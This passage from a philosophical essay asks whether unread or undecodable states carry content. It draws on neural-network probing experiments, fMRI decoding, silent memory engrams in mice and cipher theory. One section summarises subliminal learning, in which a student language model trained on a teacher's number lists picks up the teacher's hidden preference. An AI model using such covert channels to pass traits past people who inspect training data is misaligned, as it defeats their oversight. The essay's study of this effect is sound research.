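The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has a different objection, about how much of the computing the mapping does. Suppose someone claims that the rock plays chess. They need a program to translate the rock's states into moves. If the best translator is no simpler or faster than a program that plays chess without a rock, the translator is doing all the computing and the rock plays no part in explaining the moves. The same objection applies to a random network whose recoding had to learn the task.

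Conditional probing applies a similar test to information. Hewitt and colleagues give their probe the original word vectors as well as the layer's activations, and credit the layer only with what it adds. If a powerful probe can read tense from a layer but does equally well with the word vectors alone, the layer gets no credit.

This objection applies less clearly to scrambled codes. A decoder that recovers X from f(X) must do an enormous amount of computation, as the chess translator does. But the translator could find good moves without the rock, whereas nobody could work out a randomly chosen X without f(X), even with unlimited computing power. Unlike the rock, f(X) provides needed information, since it determines which of the 2ⁿ possible strings was chosen. Aaronson's point is therefore a strong reason to deny that the rock computes chess moves, but a weaker reason to deny that f(X) represents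 X. It shows that f(X) does almost nothing to make X available, but one could still hold that f(X) represents X unhelpfully.

### If only some decoders count

If we instead restrict the class of decoders, content seems to depend on the observer. When the thief steals the key, the file on the owner's laptop starts to represent a letter for the thief, although nothing in the file has changed.

This dependence on a reader is harmless if representation is a relation between a state and a reader. A substance can likewise become poisonous to a species that loses the ability to digest it, but it is still an objective fact which substances are poisonous to which species. We can calculate how much tense information a decoder with one cut-off can get from our four-level unit, and every observer should agree on the result.

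The main difficulty with this view is that we usually want content to explain something. Suppose the brain region that responds both to faces and to outlets that look like them responds differently to each, but a linear decoder can't fully separate the two sets of responses. Baker and colleagues describe a similar case to show how Level 2 allows for error. Some responses to outlets misrepresent them as faces relative to the linear decoder, but are accurate relative to a more powerful one. If a person then mistakes an outlet for a face, we want to know which description explains the mistake, and a researcher's choice of decoder can't settle that.

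Whether a brain state represents something could depend on what the rest of the person's brain can read from it. This suggests treating a system's own later stages as the privileged reader, as many researchers already do. Neuroscientists often use only decoders that a brain could plausibly implement. Hewitt and colleagues also mention work on neural networks that uses the network's own weights to define the class of decoders.

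If the reader must be part of the same system as the state, the retina and the encrypted file differ. The retina's obvious reader is the visual system behind it, while the file has no built-in reader, which may be why it seems natural to ask for whom the file represents something. By this standard, a network whose later layers can unscramble a code represents the encoded fact for itself, even if every outside probe fails to decode it.

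We still have to decide how far the later layers may change. A trained network's later layers compute one fixed function. If the class contains only that function, "usable by the system" means little more than "used by the system", and Level 2 is no longer distinct from Level 3. If we allow unlimited retraining, almost anything that is feasible to read counts as content, even in a network with random early layers. We might instead allow a small amount of learning, as Shea does when he calls a correspondence potentially exploitable if the system could readily become sensitive to it. The mathematics of usable information does not determine how much learning counts as a small amount.

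A system may also contain several readers. Baker and colleagues distinguish internal readers, such as a single brain area, from the whole animal and from outsiders. An outsider can give a state new content. For example, a login system could use someone's brain waves purely as a signature, so a pattern that meant one thing inside the brain would indicate to the login system only whose brain it was.

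### Content as part of an explanation

In *How to Think about Mental Content*, Egan makes content relative to a researcher's explanatory purposes. She distinguishes *mathematical content* from *cognitive content*. Her main example is a filter in David Marr's theory of vision that smooths an image and computes how its brightness changes from point to point. The filter's inputs and outputs have mathematical content because they stand for the arguments and values of the function it computes. They would have this content even if the same filter were part of an auditory system. Theorists add cognitive content when they describe the outputs as representing changes in light or the edges of objects, which connects the mathematics to the ability they want to explain.

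Egan calls cognitive content a *gloss* on the theory. In her thought experiment, a visual mechanism on Earth enters certain states when an object's edge is nearby. An identical mechanism on another planet, where light behaves differently, enters the same states when there is a shadow, and tracking shadows helps its owner to see. A textbook for Earth would describe the states as representing edges. A textbook for both planets might describe them as representing "edgedows", a category that includes edges and shadows. Both descriptions are correct, and which is better depends on what the readers want to know.

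The choice isn't arbitrary. Egan insists that a structure has cognitive content only because the device uses it in ways that help with the task, and that a causal link or structural match alone would not be enough. She agrees with Aaronson and Shea that mappings are easy to find. She also allows for error, but only relative to a task. In dim light, the mechanism may treat a shadow as an edge while computing its usual function perfectly, and we call this a misrepresentation because the animal fails to see what is there.

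On her account, a layer that scrambles an object's position x into g(x) has mathematical content, since its output stands for the value of g. If later layers don't use the result, it has no cognitive content, so it doesn't represent where the object is. Her view also explains how people who agree on all the facts about a network can still disagree about whether an unused state represents anything, since they differ only over the gloss. An unused state doesn't help explain any ability, so there would be little reason to give it a gloss.

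Egan's account faces a version of the regress Papineau raised about interpretation. If content depends on what a theorist wants to explain, the theorist's wishes must also have content, and we can ask where that content comes from. She replies that cognitive scientists hope to explain how anything has meaning of its own, so they would make no progress by assuming such meaning in their models. Avoiding that assumption is a reasonable policy for building models, but it doesn't explain what gives the theorist's thoughts their content.

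The regress does not arise if the reader is a mechanism. Baker and colleagues define the user of a representation as the process that takes it as input and performs the task. Such a reader needs no thoughts, just as a vervet monkey can look up when it hears the eagle call without having thoughts about danger. But Millikan and Papineau would call this reader a consumer. If defenders of the relative view rely on this kind of reader to stop the regress, they can say that a file represents a letter for its owner, but they have no separate reason to say that a state represents anything when nothing in the system reads it.

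## What experiments show about reading a state and using it

Experiments can partly settle whether anything in a system reads a given state. Researchers can try to decode a fact from the state to learn whether the fact is there to be read. They can also alter the state and observe the effect on the system's behavior to learn whether the system depends on that state. The two methods often produce different results.

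### Tense that a task did not need

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained networks on a task for which tense was useless and then checked whether a probe could still read tense from them. The task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They picked about 70,000 sentence pairs from a large collection, choosing only pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense. Since tense never varied, it couldn't help a network choose an answer. For comparison, they trained the same network designs on the same number of pairs drawn from the whole collection.

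They then trained probes to tell past from present in other sentences, where guessing would be right half the time. The verbs in the probe's test sentences did not appear in its training sentences, so it couldn't succeed by memorising verbs. For one design, the probe scored 82.79 percent after the past-only training and 82.93 percent after the ordinary training. Across all four designs, the two scores differed by at most two percentage points.

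Much of this tense information came from the networks' initial word vectors, which had been trained earlier on other text. When Ravichander and colleagues started the same design with random word vectors and trained it on the full collection, the probe scored 61.4 percent, compared with 82.48 percent with the pretrained vectors.

On the historical version of the consumer view, it matters which training the information came from. Tense may well have helped the word vectors do their original job, so it could have acquired a function there and kept it, like the tense layer in the translation model whose extra output the engineers deleted. Networks that started from random vectors had no earlier training in which the information could have acquired a function. Ravichander and colleagues report that these networks also encoded properties their task did not require, and that in artificial tasks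 networks encoded a property even when it varied randomly with respect to the right answer. A consumer theorist would say that this information is readable but isn't content.

The design does have a gap, because a property that is useless to a network may still affect it. A network that has seen only past-tense sentences has never been penalised for reacting to tense, so a present-tense sentence might well change its answer for no good reason. The experiment shows that training gave the network no use for tense, but not that its later layers ignored it. (The networks were also older designs, and Ravichander and colleagues left transformers to future work.)

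### Removing a property and watching the output

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) tested more directly whether a model uses the information in its activations. They took BERT, a language model that predicts words from their context, and removed one property at a time from its activations just before the final prediction.

Their method starts by training a linear probe for the property. If the probe relies on a direction w of length 1, we can remove that direction from the activations h by computing

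h′ = h − (w · h)w.

Then w · h′ = w · h − (w · h)(w · w) = 0, so the probe's output is the same for every word. A second probe may still succeed by using another direction, so the researchers remove that one too, and repeat until a new linear probe does about as well as always guessing the most common answer. As a control, they remove the same number of random directions.

With nothing removed, BERT predicted about 94 percent of words correctly.

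| Property removed | Probe's accuracy before removal | Words predicted after removal | Words predicted after removing random directions |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Part of speech, in 12 broad classes | 92.3% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of name, such as a person's | 93.5% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 94.3% | 93.9% |
| Grammatical relation to other words | 76.0% | 7.1% | 12.3% |

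BERT clearly depends on parts of speech. But removing information about where phrases start and end did no harm, although a probe could read both well (always guessing the most common answer would be right about 59 percent of the time). The result in the last row is hard to interpret, because the method had to remove 738 directions to eliminate grammatical relations, and removing that many at random did nearly as much damage. Across the six properties that Elazar and colleagues tried, a probe's accuracy barely correlated with how much BERT needed the property.

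BERT may still use phrase boundaries. In this test, the input included the word BERT had to predict, which is why it scored 94 percent. During its training, that word is usually hidden. When Elazar and colleagues hid it, BERT predicted 57.7 percent of words correctly. Removing information about where phrases end lowered this to 56.2 percent, compared with 57.3 percent for removing random directions. The difference is small, but unlike the first result, it suggests that BERT uses phrase boundaries. The method also removes only what a linear probe can find, and BERT may use phrase boundaries in earlier layers but not in the last one.

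A system can also make up for what researchers remove. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) describe experiments in which researchers disabled some of a language model's attention heads, the components that move information between words, and later parts of the model partly compensated. They give a similar example from mice. When researchers briefly silenced a movement-planning area on one side of the brain, its activity soon recovered. When they silenced both sides, it did not recover before the mouse had to move. Someone who had silenced only one side and looked only at the end of the delay before movement might have concluded that the area's activity didn't matter. An intervention that changes the output is therefore good evidence that the system uses what was altered. Because the system may have compensated, the lack of a change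 is weaker evidence that it doesn't.

### The decoder's dictum

Neuroscientists had faced the same problem with brain scans. Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein (2017), in *Decoding the Brain*, criticise a principle they call the *decoder's dictum*: if we can decode information from a pattern of neural activity, that is strong evidence that the pattern represents it. They reconstruct the reasoning behind it roughly as follows:

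1. If a pattern of activity represents something, the brain must have some way to decode it.
2. Neurons plausibly decode by adding up weighted signals from other neurons, which is also what a linear classifier does.
3. So if a linear classifier can read a fact from the pattern, the brain can probably read it too.
4. So the pattern probably represents the fact.

They reject the third step. Linear classifiers are simple, but they are good at finding any difference between two sets of data, including ones the brain doesn't use. In the primary visual cortex, V1, neurons that respond most strongly to lines at the same angle lie together in columns. A typical scan divides the brain into cubes called voxels, each more than 2 millimetres across, which should be too coarse to pick out the columns. Yet classifiers can identify from such scans which way a striped pattern was tilted, and researchers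 disagree about how. The classifier may be detecting slight imbalances in how the voxels sample the columns, a large-scale bias in V1's map of the visual field, or activity caused by the edges of the picture.

A classifier can decode a feature more accurately from a brain region that is less specialised for it. Most neurons in area V5/MT+ respond to the direction of motion, and neuroscientists have long regarded the area as specialised for motion, while fewer than half of the neurons in V1 are sensitive to it. Yet in one study that Ritchie and colleagues cite, a classifier identified motion correctly 86 percent of the time from V1 and only 65 percent of the time from V5/MT+. If decoding accuracy were a good guide to content, we would have to conclude that V1 represents motion better.

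Ritchie and colleagues assume that a representation must carry information and play a role in the system because of that information. Someone who uses "represents" for any statistical dependence would count successful decoding as enough to show representation. Hu and colleagues come close to this usage when they contrast information that later computations use with information that is "merely represented", which they equate with everything decodable. On their usage, BERT's last layer represents phrase boundaries whether or not BERT uses them there, whereas Harding's criteria require use.

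This disagreement is largely about the word "represent", since everyone involved can accept the same results and Hu and colleagues also want researchers to test for use. But the definition matters for states that nobody can read. If a state represents only what we can decode from it, then it doesn't represent a fact that no decoder can recover, even if the state completely determines that fact. So although this definition is more generous to unused states than a consumer theory is, it doesn't support counting unreadable information as content.

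### Linking brain patterns to what people do

Ritchie and colleagues want researchers to improve on the dictum by connecting the structure of brain activity with behaviour. They do not consider a correlation between decoding and performance enough, because a region may carry information that merely accompanies the information the brain uses. They prefer to start from a psychological model of how people make a judgement and see whether brain patterns fit it.

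In one such model, people classify clear examples quickly and borderline ones slowly. A linear classifier separates two categories with a boundary in the space of activity patterns. If the brain uses a similar boundary, people should respond faster to pictures whose patterns lie far from it.

Grootswagers, Cichy and Carlson (2018), in *Finding decodable information that can be read out in behaviour*, tested this across the visual system. They used brain scans from two experiments, each with 15 people, who viewed 92 pictures in the first and 118 in the second. Separate groups of 50 people sorted the same pictures online into categories such as animate and inanimate as fast as they could. At each point in the brain, the researchers trained a classifier on the surrounding voxels and compared each picture's distance from the classifier's boundary with its typical reaction time.

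In the first experiment, a classifier could decode whether an object was animate at 11,745 voxels, and distance from the classifier's boundary predicted reaction times for animate objects at 6,410. In the second, the numbers were 8,824 and 2,015. The difference was much larger for telling faces from bodies, which the classifier could do at 10,661 voxels, while distance predicted reaction times at only 226, and only for faces. Much of the information that a classifier can read therefore does not appear to be in a form that guides these judgements.

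However, the method can miss information that people do use. For inanimate objects, distance did not predict reaction times at any voxel in either experiment, yet people had no trouble pressing the key for "inanimate". Perhaps they press it when they find no signs of an animal, in which case there would be no separate evidence for inanimacy to measure. The reaction times also came from different people than the brain scans, and the people in the scanner were doing an unrelated task. Grootswagers and colleagues acknowledge that such a correlation does not show that the activity causes the behaviour.

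### Faces that a scanner missed

A scan can also fail to reveal information that neurons carry. Dubois ran into this problem repeatedly in the doctoral research he describes in *Studying Conscious and Unconscious Vision with fMRI* (2013). He looked for brain activity that would identify a familiar person whether someone saw the person's picture or read their name. Researchers had used electrodes to find neurons that respond this way in patients, but he found no significant evidence of them with fMRI, which measures changes in blood oxygen. He eventually began to suspect the method.

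*Single-Unit Recordings in the Macaque Face Patch System Reveal Limitations of fMRI* (Dubois, de Berker and Tsao, 2015) compared fMRI scans with recordings from individual neurons in macaques. Neuroskeptic's *Single-Unit Recordings Reveal Limitations of fMRI MVPA?* describes the design. The monkeys looked at pictures of five men, each photographed from five angles. Four monkeys had electrodes in brain regions that respond to faces and five were scanned, but only one monkey did both.

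A classifier could tell from the scans which way a face was turned, and the neurons carried this information too. But it could not tell whose face it was, although neurons in the regions nearer the front of the brain carried that information very strongly. In one of these regions, the neurons carried both viewpoint and identity, but the classifier could read only viewpoint from the scans. Dubois and colleagues attribute the difference to how the neurons are arranged. Neurons that respond most to the same viewpoint tend to lie close together, whereas neurons that respond most to the same person are more scattered.

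An invented example shows why this matters. Suppose a voxel's signal is the average firing rate of its neurons, and each neuron fires ten times a second for its preferred stimulus and twice a second for the alternative. If 80 percent of the neurons prefer faces turned to the left and the rest prefer faces turned to the right, the average is 8.4 for a left-facing picture and 3.6 for a right-facing one, a difference that is easy to detect. If half the neurons prefer one man and half prefer another, the average is 6 for both men. We could identify the man from any single neuron in that voxel, but the voxel's signal has no mutual information with his identity.

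In this example, the neurons carry information that the measurement missed. A better instrument was enough to read it, so it would be a mistake to call the neurons' state uninformative or even hard to read. Researchers who study artificial networks don't usually have this problem, because they can record every activation exactly. When a probe fails on a complete record, the likelier explanations are that the probe is too weak, that it had too few examples, or that the information isn't there.

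The recordings show that the neurons carried information about face identity, but not that the monkeys used it. They probably did, given what these regions seem to be for, but the comparison between scans and electrodes did not test this.

### A preference passed on through numbers

In *subliminal learning*, which Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025, one language model learns from data generated by another and picks up something that a person reading the same data would not notice. The effect concerns this data, not the activations inside a network, so it bears on unread states only by analogy.

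*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. Researchers tell a "teacher" model that it loves wolves, for example, and ask it to continue lists of random numbers. They keep only replies made up of three-digit numbers and separators, and train a "student" on 10,000 of these. The student starts as the same model without the instruction about wolves. After training, it may name the wolf as its favourite animal much more often than before.

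The effect turns out to be fragile. The students learned through LoRA, a method that leaves a model's original weights W₀ alone and adds a restricted correction:

W = W₀ + (α/r)BA.

Here B and A are small matrices that training adjusts, α sets the size of the correction, and the rank r limits how many independent directions the correction can use. In one series of experiments on a Qwen model, 8.9 percent of answers mentioned wolves before training. After training, 1 percent did at rank 2, 50.4 percent at rank 32 and 10.3 percent at rank 512. When Nief and colleagues trained all the weights instead, the preferences they tested did not transfer.

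The student also needed a familiar context. Every training example began with Qwen's standard opening instruction, which includes the model's name. When the researchers left that instruction out and asked about animals, the rank-32 figure fell from 50.4 to 12.9 percent.

So the numbers carry information about the teacher's preference that one kind of learner can use and another can use little or not at all, which fits the idea that usability depends on the reader. It doesn't follow that the numbers represent wolves, since nobody selected them for indicating an animal and the student's training rewards it only for predicting digits. Nief and colleagues suggest that the student reproduces the teacher's pattern of digits by acquiring the teacher's bias. If so, a consumer theorist could say that the resulting states in the student are about which digits come next, and that the fondness for wolves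 is a side effect. Papineau similarly says that the kimu's state is about snorf, although redness triggers it.

The numbers are also not unreadable in any strong sense, because someone with access to both the teacher and the student can find out where the signal is. Nief and colleagues cite earlier work by Schrodi and colleagues, who found that the effect disappears if training skips the digits on which the two models would make different predictions.

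In one of their tests, Nief and colleagues copied some activations from a student with an acquired preference into the same model without the LoRA correction and with a different opening instruction. At many positions in the text, this was enough to reproduce the preference, and they did not need a probe for the animal. Copying activations in this way can show that a network uses information in a state before anyone has worked out how to read that information from outside.

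### How long a failure to read lasts

Elazar and colleagues write that if a probe does no better than chance, the model cannot be using the information. This claim is too strong if the probe is linear, because a later layer may compute something that a linear probe cannot. A linear probe's failure may also be temporary. Linear probes failed on Othello-GPT until researchers relabelled the squares.

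Newer decoders also recover much more than one label at a time. In 2018, Conneau and colleagues' probe mostly failed to find single words in one version of their autoencoder, whereas in 2025 Nikolaou and colleagues rebuilt whole prompts from the activations of GPT-2 Small. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the networks were different and the newer method used a state for every word instead of one vector for the sentence. Nikolaou and colleagues could also check their guesses against the network, but researchers can do this whenever they have a copy of it.

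A decoder could also be a language model that takes another network's activations as input and answers questions about them in ordinary English. We would then not have to choose labels in advance. But the decoder could guess answers from the rest of its input. If we tell it that an activation comes from a sentence about the Battle of Hastings, it might answer "past tense" from that description alone. To check for this, we would need to compare its answers with those it gives for the same input without the activation.

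"No probe can read it" is therefore a claim about the decoders tried so far. It would be more informative to say which fact researchers looked for, which decoders they used and how much data they had. Without these details, we can usually conclude only that no one has read the fact yet.

### Why no experiment can confirm the remaining case

None of these experiments gives us a state that is both unreadable and unused, and there is a general reason why none could show that such a state has content. Let F be a fact that is true half the time, and consider any experiment on the state that ends in "yes" or "no". Say that it gives "yes" with probability p₁ when F is true and p₀ when F is false. Now use the experiment as a decoder by guessing that F is true after a "yes" and false after a "no". The guess will be right with probability

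½p₁ + ½(1 − p₀) = ½ + ½(p₁ − p₀).

If p₁ is 0.6 and p₀ is 0.5, for example, we would be right 55 percent of the time. (If p₀ is larger, we can reverse the guesses.) So any experiment whose results depend on F is a decoder that does better than chance. If no feasible decoder does noticeably better than chance, no feasible experiment on the state can give noticeably different results depending on whether F is true.

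Interventions also involve decoding. If researchers transplant the state into another run of the network and watch the output, the network's later layers are part of the decoding procedure. A transplant that reliably changed the output according to F would show that F is decodable.

Researchers can still experiment on how the state is produced. If a layer computes the scrambled code f(X), they can choose X and check that the same X always gives the same code and that different ones give different codes. That would be good evidence that the code depends on X, but it would not show which fact about X the code represents. Changing one bit of X flips its parity (whether the number of ones is odd or even), while changing two bits preserves it, yet the code changes just as much in both cases. We need a theory of content to conclude from these results that the code represents the parity of X, all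 of X, or nothing.

Experiments can show that a state is readable or used much more easily than they can show that it isn't. One successful decoder shows that a state is readable, and one intervention with the right effect shows that the system uses it, but however many attempts fail, the next might succeed. Showing that a state is infeasible to read requires a mathematical argument, and such arguments currently rest on unproved assumptions about one-way functions. Showing that nothing uses a state is sometimes easier. If every later weight that reads a unit is exactly zero, the network ignores that unit. This can be learned by inspecting the weights, but it doesn't show whether the unit has content.

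## Lost memories and encrypted files

People readily say that a forgotten name is still "in there somewhere", or that an encrypted file contains a letter nobody can open. If they are right, something can have content that no one can read. But the person who forgot the name might still recall it, and the letter has an author, a language and an intended reader. An unread state in a neural network may have none of these features, so we need to know which of them our judgements about the name and the letter depend on.

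### Words that come back with a reminder

A head injury that leaves someone with no memory of the previous week may have destroyed the memories or only the person's access to them. *Forgetting, Reminding, and Remembering* quotes an early writer on amnesia who found the two explanations equally justified and saw no way to decide between them.

With ordinary forgetting, we can sometimes tell whether the information is still stored. Tulving and Pearlstone (1966), in *Availability Versus Accessibility of Information in Memory for Words*, analysed the results of 929 high-school students who listened to lists of 12, 24 or 48 words. Each word or small group of words followed the name of its category, so students might hear "four-footed animals" and then "cow" and "rat". They then wrote down all the words they could remember. Half had a booklet with the category names printed in it, and the other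 half had one with only blank lines. Nobody knew beforehand which booklet they would get, so the two groups should have stored about the same number of words.

When the list had 48 words from 48 categories, students given the category names recalled about 35 words and the others about 16. The second group then got the names too, and recalled more words. Guessing explains very little of this improvement. For one 24-word list, the names led students to write down 3.1 more words on average and raised the number of correct words by 1.7. Tulving and Pearlstone estimated that lucky guesses would add only 0.16 correct words.

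Tulving and Pearlstone concluded that many of the missing words were *available* in memory but not *accessible* without the right cue. They warned against inferring what is available from what is accessible, and much the same warning applies to failed probes. The words that stayed missing even with a cue may have been lost or may have needed a better one.

A cue like "four-footed animals" narrows down the answer by itself, because there are a limited number of common animals. But you normally learn nothing about an encrypted file's contents from its key until you use the key to decrypt the file.

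### Mice that remembered under blue light

Roy, Muralidhar and colleagues (2017), in *Silent memory engrams as the basis for retrograde amnesia*, studied a more drastic loss. An *engram* is the lasting physical change that learning leaves in the brain. The researchers used mice in which neurons active during learning make a light-sensitive protein. A drug in the mice's food normally prevents this. The researchers removed the drug a day before training and put it back afterwards, so the protein marked the cells that took part in the training. In the main experiment, the marked cells were in the dentate gyrus, part of the hippocampus.

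Each mouse received three brief foot shocks in a distinctive chamber. Immediately afterwards, some mice got anisomycin, a drug that stops cells from making new proteins, and the rest got salt water. When the mice returned to the chamber the next day, the mice given salt water froze in fear, while the mice given anisomycin froze significantly less.

A day later, the researchers put the mice in a different chamber and shone blue light on the marked cells through optic fibres. Both groups froze only while the light was on. When the mice returned to the training chamber the next day, without the light, the anisomycin group still showed amnesia.

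| What the researchers changed | What the amnesic mice did |
|---|---|
| Waited 5 or 8 days before using the light | Froze under the light |
| Used a quarter of the laser's power | Did not freeze, though the salt-water mice did |
| Used half or three-quarters of its power | Froze under the light |
| Blocked input to the marked cells from the entorhinal cortex | Froze under the light |
| Blocked output from the marked cells to CA3, the next part of the hippocampus | Did not freeze, and neither did the salt-water mice |
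| Raised the level of PAK1, a protein that helps neurons grow spines, in marked cells of another part of the hippocampus | Froze more in the training chamber, without any light |

Spines are small outgrowths through which neurons receive signals. Learning normally adds spines to the marked cells, but the anisomycin mice lacked these extra spines. The pattern of connections between the marked cells and the cells they excite had survived, as a 2015 experiment from the same laboratory had suggested. Roy and colleagues infer that the pattern of connections stores the memory, and that without the extra spines ordinary cues are too weak to reactivate it. They call such an engram *silent*.

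The experimenters activated the marked cells with light without decoding the memory. The mouse's own brain used the cells' output to produce the effect, which is why blocking that output stopped it. The method resembles copying activations from one run of a network into another and observing the output. The memory's consumer, the part of the brain that uses it, still worked, but the usual cues no longer reached it.

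Freezing is weak evidence of what a mouse remembers, and a mouse might also freeze because the light itself disturbed it. *Immune activation state modulates infant engram expression across development* describes a useful control for the light's effect. Mice that had received shocks at 17 days old froze as adults when light reactivated the cells marked in infancy, but mice that had been in the same chamber at that age without shocks did not. Roy and colleagues' PAK1 experiment gives better evidence about content, because the recovery was specific to the training chamber. That suggests the surviving connections had something to do with that chamber and not just with fear.

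Retrieval problems of this kind also occur without anisomycin. *Natural forgetting reversibly modulates engram expression* reports that mice forgot a familiar object after two weeks and that their engram cells had fewer spines by then. In *Restoring access to long-term social recognition memories disrupted by sleep deprivation*, light seemed enough to bring back a sleep-deprived mouse's memory of another mouse. The effect was still present in a test two days later, without further treatment.

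The mechanism is less certain. The commentary *Rehebbilitating Memory* proposes that the drug puts the animal in an unusual internal state, which becomes part of the memory, and that the animal later fails to remember because it is no longer in that state. As evidence, it cites experiments in which another dose shortly before the test reversed the amnesia. The review *Engram cell vulnerability in neurodegeneration* adds that light also alters the excitability of neurons outside the engram, so reactivating the engram may not account for all of the improvement. Both explanations still treat the amnesia as a failure of retrieval.

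These experiments can't give us an example of an unrecoverable memory. If stimulation succeeds, the memory was recoverable all along. If it fails, the memory may be gone, or the researchers may have stimulated the wrong cells. The researchers had also marked the cells at the time of learning, an advantage that a doctor treating an amnesic patient would lack. In an unmarked mouse, the same connections might survive, but nobody would know where to aim the light.

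### Does a memory trace have content?

It is tempting to conclude that the amnesic mice's brains represented the chamber throughout. Philosophers disagree about this even for memories that work normally.

De Brigard (2020), in *The explanatory indispensability of memory traces*, adopts Norman Malcolm's account of memory traces. The experience must cause the trace, and the trace must cause the later recollection. The trace must also keep the content of the experience unchanged until then and have the same structure as what the person remembers. Malcolm denied that we need to suppose such traces exist.

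C. B. Martin and Max Deutscher argued in 1966 that remembering requires at least a causal link to the past. They imagined a painter who paints a landscape he thinks he invented. His parents recognise it as the view from a house where the family lived when he was young. The only reasonable explanation seems to be that he once saw the view and is remembering it without knowing it. They added that something must connect seeing the view to painting it, since a cause can't act across a gap of many years.

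Malcolm replied in 1977 that our ordinary explanations don't involve an intermediary. If someone asks how you know that a boat capsized last week, you can say that you saw it happen, without claiming anything about what has gone on in your brain since then. De Brigard answers that even if causes could act across a gap in time, we would still need traces to explain a good deal about memory. The mice are a good example. Every trained mouse once received a shock in a particular place, but that doesn't explain why light on these particular cells makes a mouse freeze, or why blocking their output prevents the freezing.

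So there is strong evidence for traces of some kind, but whether they have content is a separate question. Critics of the last two conditions ask what it would mean for a neural state to keep a mental content, and whether experiences have a structure that a trace could copy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on memory connects this dispute with research suggesting that people partly construct the past when they remember it.

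Hutto and Peeters (2018) defend radical enactivism, on which memory traces have no content, and they think this conflicts with the main theories of memory. *Memory without content* (2019) argues that the disagreement is shrinking, because supporters of those theories have their own reasons for moving towards traces without content. Werning develops a version of this idea in *Predicting the past from minimal traces*. He thinks a trace is only a sparse causal link to an earlier experience, and that the brain uses it to "predict" the past much as it uses sparse sensory signals to predict the present. Righetti, Fayyaz and colleagues offer a computer model as a proof of principle in *From Minimal Traces to Scenarios of the Past*. In their model, minimal traces combine with general knowledge to reconstruct a scene.

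A trace can be much simpler than the memory it helps to produce. Suppose a mouse's general knowledge lets it reconstruct any of 1,000 equally likely scenes. A trace that picks out one of them needs only log₂ 1,000, or about 10 bits, however detailed the scene is. Those bits identify the scene without describing it, much as a shelf mark identifies a library book.

The trace may still have content, however. A vervet's eagle call also carries little detail, but on Papineau's account it means "eagle". If a trace has the function of making the brain reconstruct one scene rather than another, a consumer theorist can say that it represents that scene, and that it misrepresents if it brings up the wrong one. A minimalist who denies this needs a reason other than the trace's simplicity, such as that a mere trigger can't be true or false.

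The experiments with mice don't settle this dispute, because both sides expect the light to trigger recall. But they count against one part of Malcolm's account. If a trace must cause a recollection, as he holds, the amnesic mice had no trace until the light came on, even though the light worked because of connections that were already there. Like the hiker's map before she learned to read contour lines, these connections explain the later success whether or not we say they had content beforehand.

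Consumer theorists can accept that silent engrams have content, whether they hold the historical or the present-day version of the view, because the areas that read the marked cells had a long evolutionary history and were still working. Silent engrams therefore don't support the view that a state can have content when nothing has ever been able to use it.

### Encryption with a random key

Encrypted files can be much harder to recover than silent engrams. A cipher uses a *key* to turn a readable message, the *plaintext*, into a *ciphertext*, and someone with the right key can turn it back. Claude Shannon published the mathematical theory in *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* (1949), where he distinguished ciphers from methods of concealment, such as invisible ink. Anyone who thinks of warming the paper may be able to read a message in invisible ink. With a good cipher, a thief who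 has the whole ciphertext and knows exactly how the cipher works still can't read the message without the key.

The simplest example encrypts a single bit m, which is 0 or 1. Toss a fair coin to choose a key bit k, and compute

c = m XOR k.

XOR gives 0 if the two bits are the same and 1 if they differ. (The coin that sometimes reversed the code for a sentence's tense was a key of this kind.) Suppose a thief already thinks there is a 90 percent chance that m is 1, and then sees that c is 1. By Bayes' rule,

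P(m = 1 | c = 1) = (0.9 × 0.5) / 0.5 = 0.9.

The numerator is the chance that m is 1 and k is 0, and the denominator is the overall chance that c is 1. Seeing that c is 1 therefore shouldn't change the thief's beliefs about m, and the same is true if c is 0. So I(c;m) = 0, but anyone who has both c and k can recover m by computing c XOR k.

A whole letter works the same way if it is encrypted with a random key as long as the letter, a method called a one-time pad. *Shannon's Theory of Secrecy Systems* gives this as an example of *perfect secrecy*, meaning that seeing the ciphertext doesn't change the probability of any possible message.

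We can see why with a three-letter message. Each number in the key tells us how many places to move the corresponding letter forward in the alphabet, going back to A after Z. The key (5, 11, 2) turns YES into DPU, and so does the key (16, 15, 22) with NAY. Every other three-letter word also has a key that turns it into DPU, and if the key is random, all these keys are equally likely. Even someone who tried all 17,576 keys would just get a list of every possible three-letter string.

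The ciphertext alone is uninformative, in the sense used for network states. If two files are encrypted with the same key, each ciphertext is still uninformative alone, but a thief who has both can learn how the messages differ. If c₁ = m₁ XOR k and c₂ = m₂ XOR k, then c₁ XOR c₂ = m₁ XOR m₂, because the key cancels out.

### Why a short key leaves the text fixed

Most file encryption uses a much shorter key, often 128 bits, however long the file is. Stinson (1995), in *Cryptography*, calls a cipher *computationally secure* if even the best way of breaking it takes more than some very large number of steps. The ciphertext of such a cipher may still determine the message, which perfect secrecy rules out.

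Shannon worked out roughly when it does. A random letter of the alphabet carries log₂ 26, or about 4.7 bits. English is more predictable and carries only about 1.5 bits per letter, so its redundancy is about 3.2 bits per letter. This means that a random string of n letters has a chance of only about 2^(−3.2n) of being sensible English. There are 2¹²⁸ possible keys. If a wrong key produces what is in effect a random string, the expected number of wrong keys that give sensible English is about

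2¹²⁸ × 2^(−3.2n) = 2^(128 − 3.2n).

This falls to 1 when n is 128/3.2, or 40 letters. Shannon called this length the *unicity distance*. For a 1,000-character letter, it is practically certain that only the right key gives readable text.

For a 20-letter note, by contrast, about 2⁶⁴ wrong keys would decrypt the ciphertext into sensible English, but only about 2³⁰ sensible notes of that length exist. Each possible note therefore comes from billions of keys, and even a codebreaker with unlimited computing power could learn almost nothing from the ciphertext about which note is right. With 1,000 letters, the ciphertext carries practically all of the message's roughly 1,500 bits.

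| | 20-letter note, 128-bit key | 1,000-letter letter, 128-bit key | 1,000-letter letter, one-time pad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information in the ciphertext about the text | Almost none | Practically all of it | None |
| An unlimited codebreaker without the key | Can't recover it | Can recover it | Can't recover it |
| A realistic codebreaker without the key | Can't recover it | Can't recover it, if the cipher is sound | Can't recover it |

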